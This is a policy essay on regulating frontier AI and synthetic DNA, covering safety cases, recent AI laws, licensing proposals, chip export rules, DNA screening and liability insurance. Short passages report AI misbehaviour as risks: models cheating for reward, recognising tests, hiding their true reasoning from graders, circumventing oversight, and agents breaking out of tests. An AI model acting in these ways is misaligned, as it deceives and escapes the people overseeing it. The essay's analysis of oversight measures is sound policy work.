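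*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use safety cases to justify both developing and deploying a model. A safety case reverses the burden of proof. An ordinary threshold rule lets a company carry on until a test reveals a danger, whereas a company that has to make a safety case should not proceed unless it can convincingly explain why the run is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

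OpenAI's guidelines ask for evidence about the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main recommendations:

- Developers should clean up their training tasks so that a model doesn't earn rewards for cheating.
- They should track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which training must stop.
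- The automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model might learn to write reasoning that pleases them while hiding what it is doing.
- Developers should store records of what agents do in a form that no one can alter afterwards.

Under OpenAI's proposed safety principles for frontier AI training, several senior managers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for each training run, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Performance reviews for the managers responsible for a run would also cover its safety. If nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

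Giving several people a veto is a sensible defence against optimism. If three managers each had a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. In practice they would read the same document, work for the same chief executive and probably own shares in the same company, so the figure would be higher. OpenAI's proposal leaves the decision inside the company, whereas a nuclear operator has to convince a regulator.

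The guidelines cover only RL training, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects its new safety-case process to slow its releases. But a safety case at any stage assesses only whether the system is safe enough, not whether a more capable model is worth having.

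### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest existing law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks from them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

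The Act does not require companies to get prior approval. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model will reach a set amount of training compute, so the Commission may hear about some models before training ends. But the Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could therefore remove a dangerous model from sale in Europe, but it would have trouble stopping an American company from training one in the United States. Removing an open-weight model from the market would also do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

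California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report before they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than extinction.

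The California law covers some internal use of models. Developers must assess the risk that a model will get around human oversight inside the company, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's procedures under the European and Californian laws, which apply to models it has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. But California cannot refuse to let a company train or release a model. It can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion on the stock market.

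New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much the same approach. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

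These rules should make dangerous projects easier to notice. A company that abandons its published plan can face embarrassment, and making a false statement to a regulator may be illegal even when taking the underlying risk is legal. But none of these rules makes an official responsible for deciding whether a new model's benefits justify a chance of extinction, or gives an official the power to refuse permission before training begins.

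Actualno links to a report that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX face a lawsuit intended to stop them from developing AI. The plaintiffs will probably meet the same difficulty as the opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, but they can at least point out that AI agents have already broken out of their tests.

### Proposals for a power to refuse

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that AI companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the three steps he proposed. Companies would admit outside evaluators to work alongside their staff, democratic governments and industry would together regulate the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

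On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation. Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) list five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks when they begin to train a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as when they release it. They must also report serious incidents.
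2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models and audit the companies. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to society.
3. Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one, and an agency can extend the wait. Safety work is exempt.
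5. Regulators can block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold if its safety and security have not improved to match.

This law would reach much further than California's or New York's, because officials could stop a model before the company finished training it. The waiting period would also give people time to study a model before it influenced its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends.

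As described, though, the proposal lets regulators intervene but does not clearly require a company to get permission first, so a company could probably start a run unless an official objected in time. Amodei gives no figures for the capability thresholds and would leave them to an agency. The test is whether a risk is unacceptable, so the regulator would not necessarily have to consider how large the benefits were.

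Drug regulation is a more complete model. An American drug company must submit its plans and wait 30 days before it first tests a drug on people, and the regulator can forbid the trial during that time. The company then needs approval to sell the drug, which depends on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. An AI law of this kind would require one licence before a large training run and another before release. Aviation and nuclear regulators also require approval in advance, but they mainly judge whether an aircraft or reactor is safe enough and leave others to decide whether it is needed.

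The comparison with drugs isn't perfect. A drug trial begins with a few volunteers, so a bad reaction harms only them. The nearest equivalent in AI is to train and study smaller models before starting the largest run, which OpenAI did in August. That would catch dangers that grow gradually with size, but it might miss one that appears only in the largest model.

Amodei wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is for aircraft and drugs, because one company that refused to cooperate could endanger the public. Congress would have to pass a law requiring it. Actualno reports that Anthropic is preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027, though Trump could still veto a bill.

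### Objections to licensing

Many people distrust a plan for regulating AI when it comes from a company that sells AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. An established company can afford lawyers and auditors that a new competitor can't, and it may help write the tests its rivals have to pass.

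Amodei's exemption for smaller companies answers part of this objection. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a company seeking weak rules would usually prefer a single national standard that overrides the states. Regulators could still come to depend on the companies for staff and information. It would help to pay regulators well, bar them from owning shares in AI companies, and give the evaluators a budget that the companies do not control. Self-interest is a stronger reason to distrust the present system, in which Amodei's company approves its own models, than to distrust the law he proposes.

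thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a different criticism. Amodei argues that Anthropic can improve the whole industry by setting an example, since rivals copy its safety practices when job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of them. thezvi accepts that this happens, but replies that Anthropic also encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. A licensing law based on current best practice could have the same weakness. It would hold every company to the standard of the most careful one, which may still be too low.

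A licence also needs a reliable measure of danger. Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which society could raise as safety techniques improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores because they come from the company's private code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

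This is a strong argument against tying a licence to any single number, but a weaker one against licensing itself, because companies already make these decisions with the same poor measurements. A regulator could combine several tests with expert judgement, as OpenAI did for Astra, and require the company to explain why a model with a doubtful result is safe. This would delay some harmless models.

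Open research is harder to protect. A developer can monitor people who use its model over the internet, but not people who download the weights, so a licence that required continuous monitoring would effectively ban open-weight models at the frontier. Academics and small companies would lose access to the most capable models, which some of them use for safety research. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary research would limit this harm at first. But as training gets cheaper, more groups would reach the threshold, and the regulator would have to choose between licensing a university and letting a dangerous capability spread. Since nobody can recall a released model, it makes sense to require a stronger safety case for open weights than for a model that the developer can switch off.

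Delay also does harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a six-week delay in training postpones all of that benefit by six weeks. About 700,000 more people would then die. With 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 12,000. For somebody who puts the total risk at 5%, that is one six-hundredth of it. A six-week delay might plausibly achieve this if developers spend it on serious safety work, but not if they spend it waiting for an official to start a review.

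A country that requires licences may also lose ground to one that doesn't. Amodei estimates that American companies are usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a single six-week delay would use up a tenth to a quarter of that lead. Waiting 60 to 90 days for every major new model could use up the whole lead within a few generations, unless Chinese companies slowed down too.

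## Controls on computing power and synthetic DNA

By controlling suppliers, a government can reach companies that fund their own research, which a funding ban does not affect, and people who ignore a moratorium. Anyone who wants to build a virus from scratch needs synthetic DNA, and anyone who wants to train a frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips. Supply controls can therefore reach even people who have never applied for a grant or told a colleague what they are doing.

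Controlling an input works best when few firms supply it, it has no substitute, and its use is hard to hide. The glass, metal and battery in Bostrom's imaginary bomb meet none of these conditions. Highly enriched uranium meets all three, which is one reason so few countries have nuclear weapons.

Advanced chips are fairly close to uranium in how easily they can be controlled, because very few firms make them and older chips are slower and waste electricity. DNA is harder to control because many companies sell it, some laboratories can make it themselves with benchtop synthesizers, and a tube of dangerous DNA looks like any other. But DNA suppliers have one big advantage, because each order contains the exact sequence the customer wants, while chip sellers don't learn what their chips will compute.

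### How a supplier checks an order

Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes how suppliers usually screen orders in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decides whether to make the DNA. A match alone is not enough reason to refuse, because vaccine developers often need pieces of dangerous viruses.

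Companies began to take these precautions after researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey's *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Many now follow a protocol written by an industry group, but Gammack calls it "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes loses a sale, so suppliers that skip it have an advantage. DNA makers have therefore asked for regulation. In June 2026 several of their leaders signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*).

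The software also needs constant updating, because it recognises threats by their resemblance to known ones and AI can now design sequences unlike anything in nature. In October 2025, researchers reported that some AI-redesigned proteins had got past screening software in computer tests. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. These early fixes depended on well-meaning researchers finding the weakness first.

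### The American policy of November 2026

In 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences, according to ASPR's page on the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. President Trump's May 2025 order suspending gain-of-function funding also told officials to revise or replace this framework. They issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

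The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how the system will work:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards, maintains the list of sequences of concern, and tests the screening software and the suppliers.
2. A supplier that wants approval must screen orders with software that NIST has verified, check who its customers are, and keep records for at least eight years.
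3. The screening service reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve.
4. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from approved suppliers. A violation can cost them, and sometimes their whole institution, federal funding for up to five years.

The new policy's main improvement over the 2024 version is that NIST will test suppliers instead of relying on their assurances. The policy also requires benchtop synthesizers to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Without this rule, a laboratory could make DNA on its own machine with no outside supplier checking the sequence.

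Reporting suspicious DNA orders directly to the FBI may matter as much as refusing them, because a buyer whose orders are suspicious enough to report risks investigation with each new attempt. By contrast, when one university turns down an experiment, the next may never hear about it.

The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, so they will not be fully in force until October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money (王, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 2026, drawing on reporting by *Science*). The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST falls behind, the government will have to choose between delaying the rules and approving suppliers it has not properly tested.

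Kevin Esvelt, who raised the alarm about mirror life, told *Science* that the policy will make it harder to misuse DNA. But he thinks some of its key terms are vague, including those that determine which orders suppliers must screen, and he points out that it covers only people who receive federal funding. He hopes suppliers will choose to screen everyone's orders. Gigi Gronvall adds that the policy applies only in the United States, leaves out synthesizers that laboratories already own, and doesn't address ways of making a dangerous pathogen without starting from synthetic DNA. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against natural pandemics too.

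The Nuclear Threat Initiative shares Esvelt's concern about private buyers. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen them all, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy encourages suppliers to screen every order but includes no way to enforce this, and a future president could weaken the policy without asking Congress.

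### Screening for every buyer

A law could cover the private customers. In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act with the support of Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen their orders and customers (Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and provide for audits and tests in which people pose as attackers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House has a similar bipartisan bill, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine the two early in 2027 and extend screening to American suppliers' foreign customers. California is considering its own law, though a state can do little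 about orders placed elsewhere.

Other governments are moving in the same direction. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers in the EU to check orders for dangerous sequences, regardless of who funds the research. In October 2024 Britain issued guidance asking suppliers to screen orders and customers, but did not require them to. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the United States. This is plausible for large exporters, but not for suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

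Universal screening may not be achievable soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop devices to screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if these goals are met, up to one provider in five might not screen at all. Sentinel Bio also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy for honest customers to buy, which limits how much checking a supplier can do.

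### Counting calculations

For AI, the simplest thing to regulate is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

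Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and developers can calculate how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Regulators can therefore use a compute threshold to decide which projects to examine, but not to determine whether they are dangerous. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while the California and New York laws set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Under the EU law, a company can argue that its model does not pose such risks despite its size, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing them.

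The US government has tried compute thresholds twice and abandoned both. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A week earlier the Commerce Department had announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Officials would normally have refused the licence unless the weights were going to a country on a short list of friendly ones (Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025)).

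That rule covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It would not have stopped an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States or from publishing its weights. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### How quickly a threshold loses coverage

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using only 10²⁵ FLOP after about 27 months, with a range of 17 months to nearly four years.

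A threshold can miss capable models such as DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Turning V3 into R1 took comparatively little additional computation.

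Epoch's estimate uses models released up to 2023, so it leaves out most of the later gains from training models to reason at length. It may also overstate how fast small developers benefit, because Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that many of the largest efficiency gains depend on scale and are much smaller for small models.

Whether this erosion matters depends on the danger. If the danger is that the world's most capable model will escape human control, a fixed threshold should keep working for some time, because the leading companies use more compute every year. But if a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is dangerous because it helps novices make a biological weapon, an equally capable model trained with 10²⁵ is just as dangerous, and the law no longer covers it.

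If Epoch's central rate is right, a regulator would have to lower the threshold by about 65% each year to keep covering the same capability, and would soon be supervising universities and small firms. Even a fixed threshold covers more models as spending grows. Epoch had counted more than 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. A better rule would use compute to decide which models need a quick test of their capabilities, and use the results to decide which need more.

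### Who controls the chips

A threshold is useful only if somebody can check whether companies obey it, and the chip supply chain makes this possible. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so it can impose conditions on a few factories without tracking every customer.

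The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories and the companies that package and test finished chips to do some of the due diligence. The Commerce Department bureau tightened these rules again in November 2026. A factory now needs a licence to deliver certain advanced chips to a designer that is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the designer is (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

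These controls had a large gap. From 2023, American rules barred exports of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies in any country, but those companies could apparently still rent time on chips in foreign data centres. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips during this period.

### The rule on rented computing power

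On 16 November 2026 the bureau released a rule on this kind of remote access, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. A data centre also needs permission to start selling that much computing power to such a company, even if it has had the chips for years. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

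The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. That equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). At 40% of their top speed, these chips would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years for 10²⁶. A company below the limit would therefore struggle to train a frontier model. But it could train a model the size of V3 in about four months, so better algorithms will weaken this threshold too.

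The rule will also produce a lot of information. Data centres must find out who owns and controls their customers. If they refuse to share this with a chip supplier, the supplier is presumed to know that the chips are for a forbidden use (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil generally need a licence, but American companies there are exempt if monthly reports list the buyer, the destination and the number and power of the chips. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. An official with all these reports could see where enough computing power for a large training run had accumulated, but not what it was being used for.

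The rule may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say that providing computing power was not an export, and had lobbied for a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill, but the bureau issued its rule before the Senate had acted.

The rule's purpose is to help the United States compete with China. The bureau said its earlier chip controls restrict China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". Officials review licence applications case by case, but they consider national security and foreign policy, not whether a project could end in catastrophe. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that China's foreign ministry called the new rule "economic coercion". It also says President Trump suggested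 that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one supplier to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, which would not normally be a reason for a safety regulator to delay.

Such a rule could still reduce existential risk by accident. If it slows Chinese developers, American companies will have a longer lead, which they could use to work on safety or to develop AI faster. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, hostility between competitors makes a disaster more likely, so a control that makes China more determined to catch up could increase the danger.

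### Checks built into the chip

Paperwork can't show that a chip is still where its owner says it is. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The version a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose among methods such as inspector visits, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves.

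Timing the signals could put an upper limit on a chip's distance. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have produced. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the computer. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

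The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to reporters' questions. Foster's account is not conclusive, but Nvidia designs the chips and is in a much better position than its trade association to know whether the requirements are feasible.

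In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, people familiar with the talks told Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether chips are training a frontier model or doing other work, which their location does not reveal. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and its developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then examine some of the chips and rerun small parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched the record. This could reveal a secret training run without inspectors having to watch every calculation, and it might help countries check each other's promises. But it needs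 chips with secure features, and developers would have to trust the inspectors with some of their most valuable secrets.

### Who decides what the input is for

None of these controls requires anyone to judge whether a project is worth its risk. A DNA supplier that receives a suspicious order checks whether the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the DNA. The horsepox team would probably have passed, since it worked at a well-known university and had a drug company's backing. The supplier would have had no reason to weigh the value of the vaccine against the danger, and was hardly qualified to do so. Under the chip controls, an official can refuse a Chinese company that wants to design medicines, while an American company can buy as many chips as it likes for a project that its own staff think might kill everyone.

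Suppliers would be more useful if they enforced somebody else's decision, as pharmacists do when they ask for a doctor's prescription. A DNA company could refuse to make the most dangerous sequences unless the customer showed that an independent body had approved the experiment. A data centre could refuse to begin a very large training run without a government licence. In the United States, the review body created under the July 2026 policy could decide which federally funded biology experiments to approve, but privately funded biology and AI would need a new law.

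## Liability, insurance and charges for risk

A government could also charge a project's owner for the risk and let the owner decide whether to continue. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss to other people. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so that is the fair annual charge. An owner who expects to make $3 billion a year from the project would pay the charge and continue, but one who expects to make $600 million would stop.

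The charge also rewards safety. If a precaution costing $100 million a year would halve the risk, the charge would fall by $500 million, so the owner would gain by taking it. The government doesn't have to judge how profitable the project is, which the owner knows better. But it does have to estimate the risk, and the charge may stop a good project whose benefits go mostly to other people, such as developing a cheap vaccine.

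A charge for extinction risk can amount to a ban. If each life is valued at $10 million, a company whose research had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would owe $8.3 trillion a year, far more than any company earns. If the chance were one in a billion, it would owe $83 million a year, which a large company could easily pay.

### Pricing the risk of pathogen research

In notes on a policy of this kind, Cotton-Barratt observes that nothing naturally makes scientists choose safer research, even when it would bring the same benefits. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes adding the price of the risk to the cost of a grant. If a flu project needed $1 million for staff and equipment and carried a $5 million risk charge, reviewers would fund it only if they thought it as promising as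 $6 million of other research.

The pricing proposal avoids a problem that Gryphon Scientific had when it studied gain-of-function research for the US government. Gryphon quantified the accident risk but could describe the benefits only in words, so nobody could subtract one from the other. Scientists would still judge the benefits, as they already do for every grant, and specialists would estimate the risk.

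Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to set the price. The first is compulsory insurance. A law would make laboratories liable for accidents even if nobody had been negligent, and require them to insure against the claims. Insurers would estimate the risk from accident records and models of how diseases spread. An insurer would eventually lose money if its premiums were too low, and would lose customers if they were too high.

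The alternative is a central charge. A public body would commission a risk assessment, convert the expected deaths into money, and bill every laboratory that did the work. To save paperwork, it could set one price for each category of experiments. A central charge can cover deliberate misuse, which Gryphon thought was at least as large a risk as accidents. Liability insurance is poorly suited to misuse, because victims of a terrorist attack may never prove which published paper helped the attackers. But researchers could lobby the public body for a low price, and unlike an insurer, it would not lose money by setting the price too low.

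Both methods depend on the risk of an accident, which is disputed. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate implies a charge of about $20 billion a year for one laboratory. Fouchier's estimate implies about $5,000 if a pandemic would kill 17 million people. Farquhar and colleagues reply that insurers already price terrorism, which is also hard to predict. However, insurers have seen many terrorist attacks but no pandemic from an engineered flu virus, so they would also be guessing at the risk.

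Raising a laboratory's premium after an accident would also give it a reason to hide accidents. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases, but then a careless laboratory might pay no more than a careful one. It would help to have inspectors set part of the premium according to a laboratory's equipment and training, and to fine laboratories that conceal accidents.

The charges would use up research money unless governments increased their science budgets. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the public already bears this cost, because disaster agencies and victims pay when something goes wrong. A charge would make the people who choose the experiments pay instead. Some researchers might move to a country without charges, though many would want to stay at leading laboratories. Journals could discourage others from moving by requiring proof of insurance before publishing certain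 papers.

### Why liability fails when the harm is greatest

Tort law lets injured people claim money from whoever harmed them, but it often requires proof of negligence, which can be hard to find even after a fairly small accident. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at a research site in Pirbright, England. According to Farquhar and colleagues, prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party was negligent. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, and farmers and consumers bore other costs.

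Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of negligence, would solve that problem. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things have to pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions, and Weil thinks courts should treat frontier AI development the same way.

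But a defendant can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, the expected loss is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only $100 million. It is judgment-proof for the rest. Its shareholders can lose only their investment, because the law does not let victims take shareholders' homes or savings. In Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the system killed a million people or many more.

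Insurance lets a company pay for larger harms than it could alone, but not for the largest. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, had a combined capital of less than $1 trillion in 2025. An insurer that collected a fair premium of $1 billion a year against a $10 trillion disaster would need 10,000 years to save enough to pay for it, and the disaster could happen in the first year. A disaster that large would also reduce the value of the shares and bonds the insurer had bought with its premiums.

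Proving causation is another obstacle. Investigators still disagree about whether Covid began in a laboratory, so a court could hardly have ordered a laboratory to pay for it. If a terrorist used three AI models and a dozen scientific papers to design a virus, the victims would have to work out which of those models and papers had made a difference. And if everyone died, nobody would be left to sue, so the company responsible would pay no damages for the worst possible outcome.

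A charge paid in advance avoids most of these problems, because the government collects it whether or not the disaster happens. A company that can't pay this year's charge has to stop before anyone dies. The charge is only as accurate as the risk estimate, but under liability the effective price of causing extinction is zero, which is certainly too low.

### What nuclear insurance does

The United States faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the worst nuclear accidents. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Farquhar and colleagues write that it imposed strict liability on private operators and made them buy as much insurance as the market would sell. Later amendments added an industry pool. The present system has three layers:

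1. Each nuclear power site carried $500 million of private insurance as of 2024.
2. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion.
3. The law caps the operators' liability there, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, so the pool paid nothing. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion. The American operators' $16 billion would cover only 8% of that.

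The cap is therefore a subsidy. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of such an accident, the subsidy would be worth about $1.7 million per reactor per year. A large reactor sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year, so the cap probably does little to make a bad plant profitable. It could still discourage an operator from buying safety equipment whose benefit to the public exceeds its cost, although the operator has another reason to be careful because it would lose its reactor in an accident.

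The pool also gives each operator a financial interest in its competitors' safety. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI companies that had to share the cost of a disaster might want to know how rivals contain their models.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that operators don't have to set aside money for the pool in advance. After a terrible accident, the government might close other reactors, as Japan did, just when their owners had to contribute billions. Catastrophe bonds could provide the money beforehand. Investors would deposit it, earn interest while nothing happened, and lose their deposit if there was a disaster.

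None of this would make Price-Anderson adequate for an engineered pandemic. If 17 million deaths are a loss of $170 trillion, $16 billion would cover about one ten-thousandth of it. The United States also licenses reactors, so it doesn't rely on liability alone to keep them safe. Farquhar and colleagues think that if the law caps liability for research, a regulator is essential for the most extreme risks.

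### Making companies pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that victims could never collect compensation after the worst disasters, and proposes that courts instead use punitive damages, which are payments beyond the harm the victim suffered. If a small accident showed that a company had also risked an uninsurable disaster, the company would pay for both the accident and the risk.

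Suppose a fault in an AI agent has a 1% chance of causing a break-in that does $10 million of damage. The same fault has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 million. If the break-in happened, a court would order the company to pay $10 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages. Before releasing the agent, the company would therefore have an expected punitive bill of $10 million (1% of $1 billion), equal to the expected loss from the disaster.

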